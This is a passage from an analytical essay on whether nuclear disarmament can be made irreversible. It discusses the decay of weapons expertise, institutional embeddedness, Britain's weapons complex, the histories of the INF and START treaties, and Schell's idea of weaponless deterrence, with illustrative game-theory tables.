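But the United States then stopped the decline. Congress set up commissions on the loss of expertise, the government spent large sums on the laboratories, and Y-12 resumed work in the late 1990s. The case supports Ritchie's claim that a weapons complex needs constant upkeep, but it also shows that a government can repair much of the damage if it notices the decay early and still wants the weapons.

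### How the end of nuclear testing worked

Nuclear testing is a better example of a practice that a state ended on purpose. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits them. But in 1993 President Clinton had ordered the Energy Department, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to remain able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so.

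When Clinton sought the Senate's consent to the treaty in 1997, he offered six safeguards. They included the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses experiments and simulation to keep warheads reliable without testing, and a promise to maintain the basic ability to test. The president would also be prepared to leave the treaty if a serious fault in an essential warhead made testing necessary.

Ritchie concludes that the United States committed to a supposedly irreversible test ban on the condition that it kept a plausible way to resume testing. That option did not satisfy the Senate, which rejected the ban in 1999, but the United States continued to observe its testing moratorium. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state, similarly argues that keeping a reserve stockpile of warheads made American reductions possible.

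The ability to test then decayed, although the government was trying to preserve it. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, where workers held training exercises, and the site had a roster of retired people with testing experience. In 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would cut the preparation time to 18 months. Twenty years later, a study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet even the official deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It cited John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force counted 15 specialties that a test requires, from containing the explosion to drilling for samples afterwards, and thought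 the country no longer had the expertise to combine them.

How serious the loss was depends on the purpose of the test. In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it could conduct a simple test in 6 to 10 months if the government waived some of the usual procedures. It estimated that a fully instrumented test of an existing warhead would take 24 to 36 months, and that a test to develop a new capability would take 60 months. Hopkins and Steeves were thinking mostly of scientific tests. A government that only wanted to demonstrate that its weapons worked could presumably manage with much less.

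The United States also kept its warheads and the people who look after them. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, whose research Ritchie cites, describe stockpile stewardship as "sociotechnical repair", in which the laboratories got new equipment, new ways of working and a new justification for their existence. Only one practice decayed, within a complex that remained very well funded.

Ritchie infers that a disarmed state would find it very hard to keep a dormant weapons complex ready for use, given that the United States could not even stay ready to resume nuclear testing. This seems reasonable, but the United States had a substitute for testing and no urgent reason to resume. A disarmed state that suspected its neighbours of preparing to rearm might try much harder.

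### Building institutions to manage an ending

Disarmament also requires new institutions. Ritchie uses the phrase "governance of termination" for the bodies, rules and budgets a government needs to close something down and deal with what is left. His example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme through which the United States helped the former Soviet republics secure or eliminate weapons from 1991 onwards. Alongside work on missiles and fissile material, the wider American effort paid for civilian research by weapons scientists, set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, and tried to bring commercial employers to Russia's closed nuclear cities.

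These programmes addressed skills directly, by giving people with dangerous knowledge other work. Ritchie acknowledges that results varied and that the projects aimed at eliminating weapons and materials were among the more successful. This is a difficulty for a view that puts so much weight on skills. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody was trying to end Russian weapons expertise as such. Russia was keeping its arsenal, and the Americans were chiefly worried that its scientists would sell their services abroad.

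### How the weapons become part of a state

Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote the 2011 companion to the VERTIC study. As Wilton Park (2021) notes, the companion covers the political, societal, legal and military-technical aspects of irreversibility. This range matters because a state could retire all its weapon designers and still have armed forces and laws designed around a nuclear arsenal, and voters who expected it to have one.

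Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, explains how this comes about. He identifies six changes that a state goes through when it moves from developing nuclear weapons to deploying them:

1. it builds an industry to make the weapons and bases from which to operate them;
2. its armed forces and diplomats incorporate the weapons into their plans;
3. it enters into rivalries in which each side's weapons justify the other's;
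4. its leaders and public come to see the weapons as part of the national identity;
5. its officials settle on a story about why it needs them, and doubting that story can disqualify a person from policy work;
6. other states, especially the great powers, accept its arsenal as a fact.

Walker calls a state that has been through all six "embedded", meaning highly resistant to reversal, and argues that disarmament would have to undo each of them. Of the six, VERTIC's levels deal at length only with the industry. A disarming state would also have to rewrite its military doctrine, calm its rivalries and stop treating the weapons as a mark of status. Walker thinks it would then need to embed abstinence more thoroughly than a state that had never had the bomb.

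Walker and Ritchie differ slightly over South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. Ritchie cites research by Steven Flank that treats the South African programme as a weapons complex the state assembled and then took apart, and says it is close to a case of an established nuclear-armed state disarming. Walker points out that South Africa had built seven warheads but showed none of his six signs of embeddedness. If he is right, we can learn rather little from its success about what Britain or France would face.

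Embeddedness also makes disarmament less likely to begin. Ritchie mentions the usual sources of resistance, such as interest groups, party politics and the uneven distribution of costs. His article is about what would happen after a government sincerely decided to disarm, so he doesn't need to show that the decision is likely. But resistance could continue after the decision. People who had opposed closing a laboratory could argue for keeping a small team together just in case, which would leave the state in weak decline.

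### What Britain would have to take apart

Ritchie has also applied his approach to the United Kingdom in a research report and an interactive map. The University of York's *Mapping the UK nuclear weapons complex* describes the map as a picture of a "system of systems", meant to show what it takes to sustain the complex and how hard it would be to rebuild during or after disarmament.

Scientists at Aldermaston design Britain's warheads and make their nuclear components, and workers at nearby Burghfield assemble and dismantle them. The navy keeps warheads at Coulport in Scotland and bases its submarines a few miles away at Faslane. BAE Systems builds the submarines at Barrow-in-Furness, and Rolls-Royce makes their reactors in Derby. The Trident missiles come from a stock that Britain shares with the United States. A much larger network of suppliers supports these sites. The UK government's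 *The UK's nuclear deterrent* puts the whole enterprise at about 47,600 jobs and 3,000 supplier companies. It also forecasts a need for around 65,000 workers by 2030, so Britain is currently adding to the institutions and skills it would one day have to unmake.

Walker also mentions a political custom, in which each new prime minister writes a private letter on the first day in office telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Ending the custom would cost nothing and would not slow rearmament. In Walker's terms it would still matter, because the letter helps make the weapons part of a leader's role.

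It is hard to say where the weapons complex ends. Ritchie describes it as part of wider nuclear and military sectors, which are themselves part of British energy and industry. Britain's attack submarines carry no nuclear weapons, but their reactors run on highly enriched uranium. If Britain gave up its warheads and kept these submarines, the shipyard at Barrow, the reactor factory at Derby and many of their suppliers would stay in business. Ritchie notes that any state with military reactors or a mature civil nuclear industry is better placed to reverse disarmament. He argues that giving these up would make a state's disarmament more irreversible, but doesn't insist that a disarmed state must do so.

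Ritchie's framework suggests that closing Coulport would do less to prevent a return to nuclear weapons than ending design and component work at Aldermaston for long enough that its experienced staff retired without successors. Britain could replace the Coulport store fairly easily, but ending the work at Aldermaston would stop people from practising the skills that are hardest to write down. Ritchie also attaches great importance to stigma. He compares nuclear weapons with slavery and chemical warfare, which a British government would now find extremely difficult to make respectable again. For Britain in particular, an end to American missile supplies would be a further obstacle, which a new government in London could not remove by itself.

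Unusually, the British government has sponsored Ritchie's research on dismantling its own nuclear weapons. The University of York's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that the United Kingdom and Norway have funded research on irreversibility since 2021, and that Ritchie led two projects with King's College London and VERTIC. He grants that critics could reasonably call this a performance by a government that has no plans to disarm. He answers that views within the British government differ, and that officials from states without nuclear weapons also see value in the groundwork.

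### Whether anyone could check it, and whether it would last

Inspectors can count centrifuges, but they have no comparable way to measure what a group of engineers can still do. This is difficult even for a government assessing its own staff. In the United States, for example, well-informed specialists doubted that the country could meet its own deadlines for nuclear testing. A foreign inspector would know less, and the inspected state would have reasons to exaggerate how much expertise it had lost.

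Some outward signs are easier to check. Mayhew and colleagues include an end to investment in weapon design laboratories among the disarmament steps they consider, and budgets, building work and recruitment all leave traces. These traces would help show whether a state was training new designers, but would be much less useful for finding 20 experienced designers who had moved to a university physics department.

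The technical view's objection, that a new leader or threat could restore the motive to rearm, applies here too. Wilton Park (2023) warned that the motive can return quickly, while the expertise needed to rebuild will survive for generations. This weakens Ritchie's argument, because a crisis could revive a state's interest in nuclear weapons within months, and its skills might take decades to fade. Ritchie himself quotes the finding of Peter Stegmaier, another scholar of declining technologies, that almost nothing disappears completely at first. In the early years after disarmament, when rivals would probably be most nervous, other states would have to rely mainly on the destruction of pits, fissile material and plants.

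Ritchie concedes that a sufficiently determined state could probably rearm, but he thinks motive and means are linked. A government that wanted the weapons back would need money, recruits and political allies, and the longer the weapons complex had been gone, the fewer people would have an interest in helping. Stigma would make those allies harder to find, but it doesn't always deter governments. Syria used chemical weapons in the 2010s, long after most of the world had outlawed them.

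The loss of skills could also provide some protection against cheating, a point Ritchie does not discuss. A state that had hidden a few pits would still need people who could build reliable warheads around them. If those people had retired 30 years earlier, the hidden pits would be less useful.

How hard it would be for a disarmed state to rearm depends on the kind of weapon it wants. Ritchie accepts that a simple fission bomb delivered by aircraft would be much easier to recover than a compact two-stage warhead for a long-range missile. His case is therefore strongest for arsenals like those Britain and the United States have today. North Korea built its first bombs without an earlier generation of weapon designers to learn from, and a disarmed nuclear-weapon state would have better records and know that it had succeeded before. Its rivals might consider even a handful of crude bombs a serious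 threat.

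## The view that commitments must be binding, and how past treaties held up

If France dismantled all its nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not expressly forbid it to build new ones. France would still count as a nuclear-weapon state, so neither the promise never to acquire nuclear weapons nor the duty to accept full safeguards would apply.

Most states without nuclear weapons want to close this gap with a treaty that binds everyone and provides for inspection. They argue that a government can undo any step it took voluntarily, and that others can hold it to account only if it first accepted an obligation. Few of these states think a treaty could physically stop a government from rearming.

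### The case for law

The Non-Aligned Movement asks for the widest coverage. In papers from 2015 to 2019, which Norway and the United Kingdom quote, its members called on states to irreversibly and verifiably stop producing fissile material for weapons, eliminate all existing stocks, convert every weapons plant and close the remaining test sites. These demands go much further than action 17 of 2010, which concerned only surplus material. The Movement also insists on the right to peaceful nuclear energy, so its position is strict about arsenals but lenient about civil enrichment.

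The best evidence for the legal view comes from the voluntary safeguards that the nuclear-weapon states accept. Some of America's allies supported the New Agenda Coalition's complaint that a state could withdraw surplus material from these safeguards. In 2013 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group that includes Australia and Japan, objected that some of the agreements also let a nuclear-weapon state take a whole plant off the list open to inspectors, which the group considered inconsistent with action 2. A nuclear-weapon state with such an agreement could legally move plutonium from a civil store into a weapon, whereas Japan would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty by doing so. Under the Coalition's fairly modest remedy, each nuclear-weapon state would still choose what to submit but could not take it back.

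Advocates of binding commitments can also point to a missed opportunity. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of autumn 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, quickly and without a treaty or inspections. Gorbachev also offered to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. Mayhew and colleagues report that the United States declined, and that by 1994 Russia had withdrawn the offer. Both countries kept to the cuts for many years, but when the US State Department later judged Russia's forces "inconsistent" with its promises, there was no treaty to enforce.

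In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) find that governments can in general take unilateral steps quickly and fit them to their own circumstances, but that the same flexibility lets them reverse those steps abruptly. They advise a government that wants others to reciprocate to choose steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to undo.

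### What the prohibition treaty requires

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, goes furthest in making irreversibility a legal duty. Article 2 requires each state that joins to declare whether it ever had nuclear weapons and whether it has eliminated its programme. Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can disarm first and then have an international authority verify the result, or it can join while still armed and follow a binding plan with a deadline. Either way, it must accept the "elimination or irreversible conversion of all nuclear-weapons-related facilities", followed by safeguards on its remaining nuclear material.

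This requirement goes well beyond action 18 of 2010, because it covers every weapons-related facility and makes the change compulsory. But the treaty does not define "irreversible", and an enrichment plant converted to make reactor fuel can be converted back as long as its centrifuges remain. The only barriers would be the legal promise and the inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues regard the treaty's aim as more modest than the top level of the VERTIC scale, because a disarmed state could keep a civil nuclear industry.

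The larger difficulty is that the duty to eliminate a weapons programme binds no state known to have one. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and neither are the NATO members, Australia, Japan or South Korea. South Africa is a party, but it had dismantled its weapons long before it joined.

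The parties opened their first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026 and closed it with a joint declaration. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

### What governments told the Vienna Center

Mayhew and colleagues at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held 16 off-the-record interviews and ran an anonymous survey, hearing from three of the five nuclear-weapon states and 14 states without nuclear weapons. In the survey, they listed nine steps, from taking warheads off missiles to destroying all enrichment and reprocessing plants. For each step, they asked whether a political commitment, a treaty without verification, or a treaty with verification would give confidence that a state had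 taken it and was not reversing it.

Nuclear-weapon states and states without nuclear weapons both mostly chose the treaty with verification. No state without nuclear weapons would accept anything less for the destruction of plants that make fissile material for weapons. The only exception among the nuclear-weapon states was one that said a political commitment would be enough to end weapons work at design laboratories. One official from a state without nuclear weapons quoted the Latin maxim *nullum crimen sine lege* (no crime without law) and wanted every commitment put into law as early as possible.

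Most respondents also doubted that a disarming state's own declaration could assure others that it was not rebuilding its military plants. Two of the three nuclear-weapon states strongly disagreed that it could. In the interviews, one view was that political declarations were "instantaneously reversible", and another was that they were "better than nothing".

States have sometimes been satisfied with less than a treaty. When France declared that it had irreversibly dismantled its fissile material plants and its Pacific test site, other governments broadly accepted this without intrusive inspection. France had invited an IAEA mission to the test site and had shown diplomats, outside experts and journalists around the plants. North Korea invited only journalists when it announced in 2018 that it had destroyed its Punggye-ri test site, and did not declare the destruction irreversible. Other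 countries now suspect it of rebuilding the site. The French declaration may have been more believable because France had plenty of fissile material and no evident wish to make more.

The wide agreement on verified treaties hides disagreement about nearly everything such a treaty would contain:

| Question | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Which treaty should be the framework? | No majority; the prohibition treaty narrowly first, the Non-Proliferation Treaty last | Two for several new agreements, one for the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
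| Would carrying out the 2000 and 2010 commitments raise confidence? | All said yes | One agreed, two disagreed |
| Must the Non-Proliferation Treaty change so that every state accepts full safeguards after disarmament? | Most agreed | One agreed, one disagreed, one was unsure |
| Who should verify? | Mostly the IAEA or a new international body | Mostly the disarming states themselves, with the IAEA checking some material and plants |
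| Should the disarming states alone pay for verification? | Two thirds said yes | One said no, two were unsure |

The answers about the 2000 and 2010 commitments are the most discouraging for anyone hoping to build on them. An official from a state without nuclear weapons objected to calling them "past" commitments because, in the official's view, they still apply.

The sample included three nuclear-weapon states, so a single answer makes up a third of their result. The survey also asked what would inspire confidence, and it is easier to say that a treaty would do so than to support one that your government would have to sign. One official from a nuclear-weapon state thought an irreversibility treaty was infeasible at present. Another respondent from that group said that a change of national policy could reverse any of the proposed arrangements for fissile material, including those under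 IAEA safeguards. Past arms control treaties provide some evidence on whether that is right.

### A class of missiles destroyed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is probably the best example of binding and verified elimination. Over three years, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, almost 2,700 in total. They exchanged data on each missile from production to destruction, let inspectors visit bases, and accepted permanent monitors outside missile assembly plants. They also set up a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, to settle disputes.

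The treaty eliminated missiles but left most of the rest of each side's weapons programme in place. Both sides destroyed the outer bodies of the warheads but kept the nuclear devices inside. They could still build missiles of the same range for ships and aircraft, and their missile factories stayed open.

Inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was destroyed. They ended in 2001, partly to save money, but the ban had no end date. By then some in Russia wanted conventional ground-launched missiles of this range, which the treaty also banned. From about 2008, Russia tested a cruise missile that the United States believed violated the treaty. Russia replied that American missile defence sites in Europe used launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, and the treaty collapsed.

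Specialists disagree about why the treaty collapsed. Mayhew and colleagues think that ending inspections let suspicions grow and ultimately led to its demise. Rodgers and Williams, in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, blame a changed political landscape and Russia's nuclear ambitions more than any flaw in the treaty's design. Their explanation seems stronger, because the United States detected the suspect tests without inspectors but had no way to make Russia stop. The commission for settling disputes still existed, but the two governments never used it properly. Inspections might still have helped by giving both sides some agreed facts and keeping their officials in regular contact.

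The destroyed missiles never returned to service, and for about three decades the treaty kept most such weapons out of Europe. But both countries could still design new ones, and a state that wanted them again needed only to break or leave the treaty. After the treaty collapsed, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles. In Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich writes that this moratorium was over by March 2026, though he thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe for a time.

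### Bombers, ceilings and an expiry date

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, covered longer-range weapons and was in force from 1994 to 2009. It let each side convert heavy bombers from nuclear to conventional roles. According to Mayhew and colleagues, conversion only had to be "to the satisfaction" of the other party, and the two sides never fully agreed on how to do it. Russia objected that the United States could convert its bombers back, although this would take time and effort. The two sides could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the conversion was irreversible enough. The treaty worked despite this disagreement because both governments wanted it to.

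Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The real number could be higher, because a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more. Neither side had to destroy any warheads, and both could store the ones they took off missiles. Over the treaty's life, the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 24,000 notifications about their forces.

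New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that visa and travel restrictions gave the Americans an advantage. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty provided only for withdrawal. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's ceilings. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, notes that this left the two largest arsenals without a working verification system for the first time since 1972.

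New START expired in February 2026, after the parties had already used the one extension it allowed. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's ceilings for at least another year, and Stefanovich thought in March 2026 that this still appeared to hold "to some extent". Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders have to rely on satellites and other intelligence, which are poor at showing how many warheads a missile carries.

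The legal limit therefore ended in a day, while the forces it had limited stayed much the same at first. Either country could now take warheads out of storage and put them back on its missiles. On the VERTIC scale, this is close to the easiest kind of reversal. New START gave its parties 15 years of predictability but did very little to make their reductions irreversible.

### Britain's ceiling

No treaty has ever limited the number of British warheads. In 2010 the government said it would lower the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. In March 2021 it cited a worsening security environment and raised the ceiling to 260. It also stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and for the warheads and missiles on its submarines.

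The new figure was an upper limit, so it did not show how many warheads Britain had or meant to build. The reversal was still easy, because the government needed no other state's consent, gave no notice period and broke no numerical obligation. Critics could cite Article VI and step 5, but neither specifies a number of warheads. Britain was also able to carry out its decision because it had kept its warhead factories and a stock of fissile material.

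This example supports advocates of binding law, since a treaty limit of 180 would at least have forced Britain to withdraw or renegotiate, though it might not have changed the decision. A British government that expected to need more warheads might also have refused to sign such a treaty in 2010.

### The irreversibility paradox

Rodgers and Williams base their argument on this reluctance. States want an agreement to last, because they accept limits only in return for lasting limits on their rivals. But they also want to be able to respond if the world becomes more dangerous. Negotiators can persuade them to agree by including a way to leave, but this makes it easier to undo what the agreement achieved.

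Rodgers and Williams argue that making disarmament irreversible involves a trade-off, because the measures that best reassure a rival also take away a state's insurance against that rival. They model this idea on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about inspections. An inspector who visits a base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If inspections reveal too little, the other side cannot trust the agreement, but if they reveal too much, the inspected side may be safer without it.

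The usual withdrawal clause, worded almost identically in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the intermediate-range treaty, New START and several others, lets a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used the clause in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the spread of missiles to other countries, and in 2019 to leave the intermediate-range treaty over Russia's alleged cheating. North Korea used it in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia announced after the New START negotiations that a build-up of American missile defences could count as an extraordinary event.

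Domestic politics help explain why the clause is so common. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on it in the intermediate-range treaty. He feared that Soviet superiority in tanks might one day make the missiles necessary again.

Rodgers and Williams tested their idea on six cases. Two were the US–Russian plutonium agreement, which Russia suspended, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned in 2018. The other four cover a wide range of designs:

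| Agreement | Legal force | Inspections | Exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Binding, no end date | None | Withdrawal clause | Still in force, after large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Intermediate-range treaty (1987) | Binding, no end date | On site, until 2001 | Withdrawal clause | Collapsed in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991) | Not binding | None | None needed | Observed for years; Russia later judged inconsistent |
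| New START (2010) | Binding, with an end date | On site, until the pandemic | Withdrawal clause and expiry | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

They conclude that more flexible agreements last longer because governments can adapt them and win domestic support for them more easily. Their cases do not really support this. The intermediate-range treaty had no end date and lasted about twice as long as New START, which had one. All three binding treaties in the table have a withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why one survived and the others did not. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only one of the six that they count as still working fairly well, is a questionable example of durability, since President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme while belonging to it. Members are also supposed to report each year on their relevant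 research, but only 98 of 185 did so in 2022, the best year so far.

Rodgers and Williams call their study a "first cut" and acknowledge that most of the agreements collapsed. With six cases chosen for their variety, the study cannot separate the effect of an exit from the effects of inspections, rivalry or a change of president. It also leaves out agreements that states refused to sign, which would show whether an exit makes states more willing to sign. None of the six agreements required a state to give up all its nuclear weapons.

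The cases better support another of their conclusions, that agreements depend on what governments want. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces whom they interviewed, argued that four nuclear-weapon states have stopped producing fissile material for weapons because they do not need more, and that formal agreements and verification had little to do with it. The intermediate-range treaty also fits this explanation, since it held while neither side badly wanted the missiles and failed after Russia came to want them.

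### How advocates of binding law reply

One answer is that arms control is a poor guide to disarmament. Rodgers and Williams cite Kjølv Egeland, a critic of the step-by-step approach, who urges extreme caution in drawing general lessons about disarmament from limited arms control. Arms control treaties let their parties keep large arsenals, trained staff and working factories, so a government that left one could quickly do what the treaty had banned. A government that left a disarmament treaty after closing its plants would have much more to rebuild. Rodgers and Williams reply that most nuclear-armed states still favour a gradual approach based on verified agreements, which makes past agreements worth studying, and that the American stockpile has fallen by 88% from its Cold War peak.

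The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence for the advocates. It has the standard withdrawal clause, yet only North Korea has left. Mayhew and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of the parties never wanted the weapons, so the treaty does not fully explain their restraint. But some that could have built them, including Japan and Germany, have stayed in for decades. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals in nuclear technology, went further and set up a joint agency in the early 1990s to inspect each other's nuclear material. Wilton Park's *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) records participants' interest in how such rivals cooperated despite low trust. Participants also wanted states without nuclear weapons to host some of the discussions, so that new work on irreversibility would not push aside those states'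 earlier work on disarmament.

Advocates of binding commitments can accept that politics brought down the intermediate-range treaty and still want stronger law. A stronger treaty could require inspections for as long as the ban lasts and provide a way to settle disputes before they reach presidents. Some officials told the Vienna Center that a bad political climate was no excuse for waiting, since the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated arms control during the Cold War.

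Enforcement is harder to fix. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the five nuclear-weapon states can each veto any action against themselves. In his 2011 study, Ian Anthony proposed making disarmed status an absolute legal requirement and building the Council's future role into the agreement, but the five would have to consent to this. Council sanctions also failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program, even though North Korea has no veto.

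Mayhew and colleagues expect nuclear-weapon states to want a withdrawal clause in any disarmament treaty, and some other states to oppose having one. The prohibition treaty is a compromise. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it allows withdrawal over extraordinary events, but its Article 17 requires 12 months' notice instead of three. A state that is fighting a war when the 12 months end must stay in until the war is over. A year's notice could give other states much more warning if the government gave notice before it started rebuilding its weapons. A government that wanted a head start would probably begin in secret and announce its withdrawal later, so other states would still need inspectors, and rebuilding would still need to take a long time.

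## The case for keeping the ability to rebuild

The three views described so far all treat a long rebuilding time as desirable. Some supporters of disarmament would rather keep it short, as long as every former nuclear power has the same ability to rebuild. They think states will be more willing to give up their weapons, and less tempted to cheat, if each knows it could respond in time if another state cheated. Christopher Ford also wants disarmament to stay reversible, but he is much more doubtful that disarmament is a good idea.

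### Schell's argument

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, set out the best-known version in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He wanted to show how states could abolish nuclear weapons without first creating a world government, for which he saw almost no demand. His argument has four steps:

1. People cannot unlearn how to make nuclear weapons, so a country that has made them once can make them again.
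2. A government thinking of breaking an abolition agreement would know this about its rivals, and would have to expect them to rearm too.
3. It would soon face the same nuclear threat as before, with no lasting advantage, so it has good reason to stay disarmed.
4. If the ability to rebuild is enough to deter, the weapons themselves are unnecessary and states can dismantle them.

In weaponless deterrence, the known ability of other disarmed states to rebuild their weapons deters each one from rearming. Jonathan Schell did not want a world police force to enforce disarmament. He expected the agreement to hold because every nation would know that a breakdown was "to no one's advantage". Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government, quoted him on this in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books in June 1984.

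States would gain time, as McFarlane (1984) explained in a review also called *The Abolition*. When missiles are ready to launch, nuclear destruction is moments away. Taking the warheads off adds the time it takes to put them back, and dismantling them adds the months or years it takes to build new ones. Schell used the same interval to reassure military planners, since it was also the longest they would have to wait to get their weapons back. McFarlane, who wanted disarmament, was disappointed that the plan still relied on deterrence. Zuckerman thought the plan amounted to telling governments to "agree to agree".

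Schell and Zuckerman also disagreed about how quickly a state could rebuild. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* defending Schell's book, a reader named John Clarke gave Schell's figure as about a month. Zuckerman replied that no country could rebuild that fast after getting rid of everything it had. But Schell did not expect countries to get rid of everything. According to Cliff and colleagues, George Perkovich and James Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, read him as wanting former nuclear powers to keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants, or at least be allowed to. That would put these countries at about the lowest of VERTIC's five levels.

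The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* outlines Schell's plan, which begins with a freeze on existing arsenals, followed by an agreement to abolish them and then defences against nuclear attack. The defences would presumably make a cheater's first few weapons less useful. The idea of deterring one country's rearmament with another's was already decades old. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, also relied on it. As Ford describes the report, a state that seized internationally controlled plants or material would have to expect other states to do the same.

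Schell later moved away from detailed plans for rearming. In *Reaching Zero*, a 2010 essay for The Nation, he wrote that conventional forces would surely be enough to deal with a state that cheated. He still thought some deterrence would survive at zero and saw no sharp break between a few hundred weapons and none. But he now hoped that states would eventually leave deterrence behind, as the abolition of nuclear weapons became a moral and legal change as lasting as the abolition of slavery. This is close to Ritchie's view of stigma, with the ability to rebuild providing support in the early years.

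### Hidden warheads and national insurance

The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) gives a more practical reason for letting states keep the ability to rebuild. Its committee thought that no inspection system could rule out a few "bombs in the basement." A government that suspects its rivals of hiding warheads has a motive to hide some itself, and that motive would be weaker if the government could lawfully keep the means to rebuild quickly.

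Under the arrangement the committee described, states would put their remaining weapons plants, materials and components under international monitoring. If one of them tried to retrieve anything, alarms would alert the others, who would then assemble and disperse weapons of their own. The committee thought the rules could range from allowing only theoretical research to allowing stocks of finished components.

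The Obama administration made a related argument in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. It held that the United States would need modern plants and skilled weapon designers "even in a world with complete nuclear disarmament", as "the ultimate insurance against nuclear break-out by an aggressor". Cliff and colleagues cite the physicist Zia Mian, who observed that this essentially made Schell's point official policy. But Schell's proposal required each former nuclear power to have a comparable ability to rebuild, while the administration was planning for America's own. Other countries could reasonably think this would give the United States a head start in rebuilding its arsenal.

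### When equal rebuilding times deter

A simple example shows how much a head start matters. Suppose countries A and B have both disarmed. A starts to rebuild, and B starts as soon as it notices. A's lead is the period in which only A has weapons:

lead = time B takes to notice + B's rebuilding time − A's rebuilding time

The figures below are invented, in months, and count the time to a first batch of ten warheads.

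| Situation | A's rebuilding time | B's rebuilding time | Time B takes to notice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, and B notices quickly | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal, but B notices late | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| A is better prepared | 8 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| A reveals ten hidden warheads | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A reveals ten hidden warheads, but B can rebuild in a month | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the rebuilding times are equal, they cancel out and the lead is the time B takes to notice. Shortening both from 12 months to one would not reduce the lead, but it would cut B's warning time from 11 months to nothing, leaving no time for diplomacy or sanctions. In this example, a short rebuilding time for everyone helps only against hidden warheads, where it cuts the lead from 12 months to one. Schell's arrangement is therefore attractive only to people who worry more about hidden warheads than about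 an open race.

Whether a lead tempts anyone depends on what it is worth. Give each country a score of 10 if both wait and 4 if both start rebuilding at once. The other scores depend on what the first country could do with its lead:

| What A could do with a lead | A starts, B waits: A's score | A waits, B starts: A's score | When waiting is better for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little, because B will catch up | 5 | 3 | If B is at least 17% likely to wait |
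| Destroy B's weapons plants | 8 | 0 | If B is at least 67% likely to wait |
| Force B to surrender | 12 | 0 | Never |

In the middle row, if *p* is the chance that B waits, A can expect 10*p* from waiting and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from starting. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds. The same calculation applies to B.

In the first row, deterrence works as Schell expected, because a country would need to be almost certain of its rival's bad intentions before starting to rebuild. In the last row, deterrence fails completely. In the middle row, both countries would still rather stay disarmed, since 10 is more than 8. But a crisis that lowered each country's confidence in the other from 90% to 60% would make rebuilding the better choice for both, even if neither wanted an advantage. Equal rebuilding times are therefore not enough for weaponless deterrence. Each country must also notice the other's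 preparations quickly and be able to keep its own plants working if the other gets weapons first.

### Easier cheating and vulnerable plants

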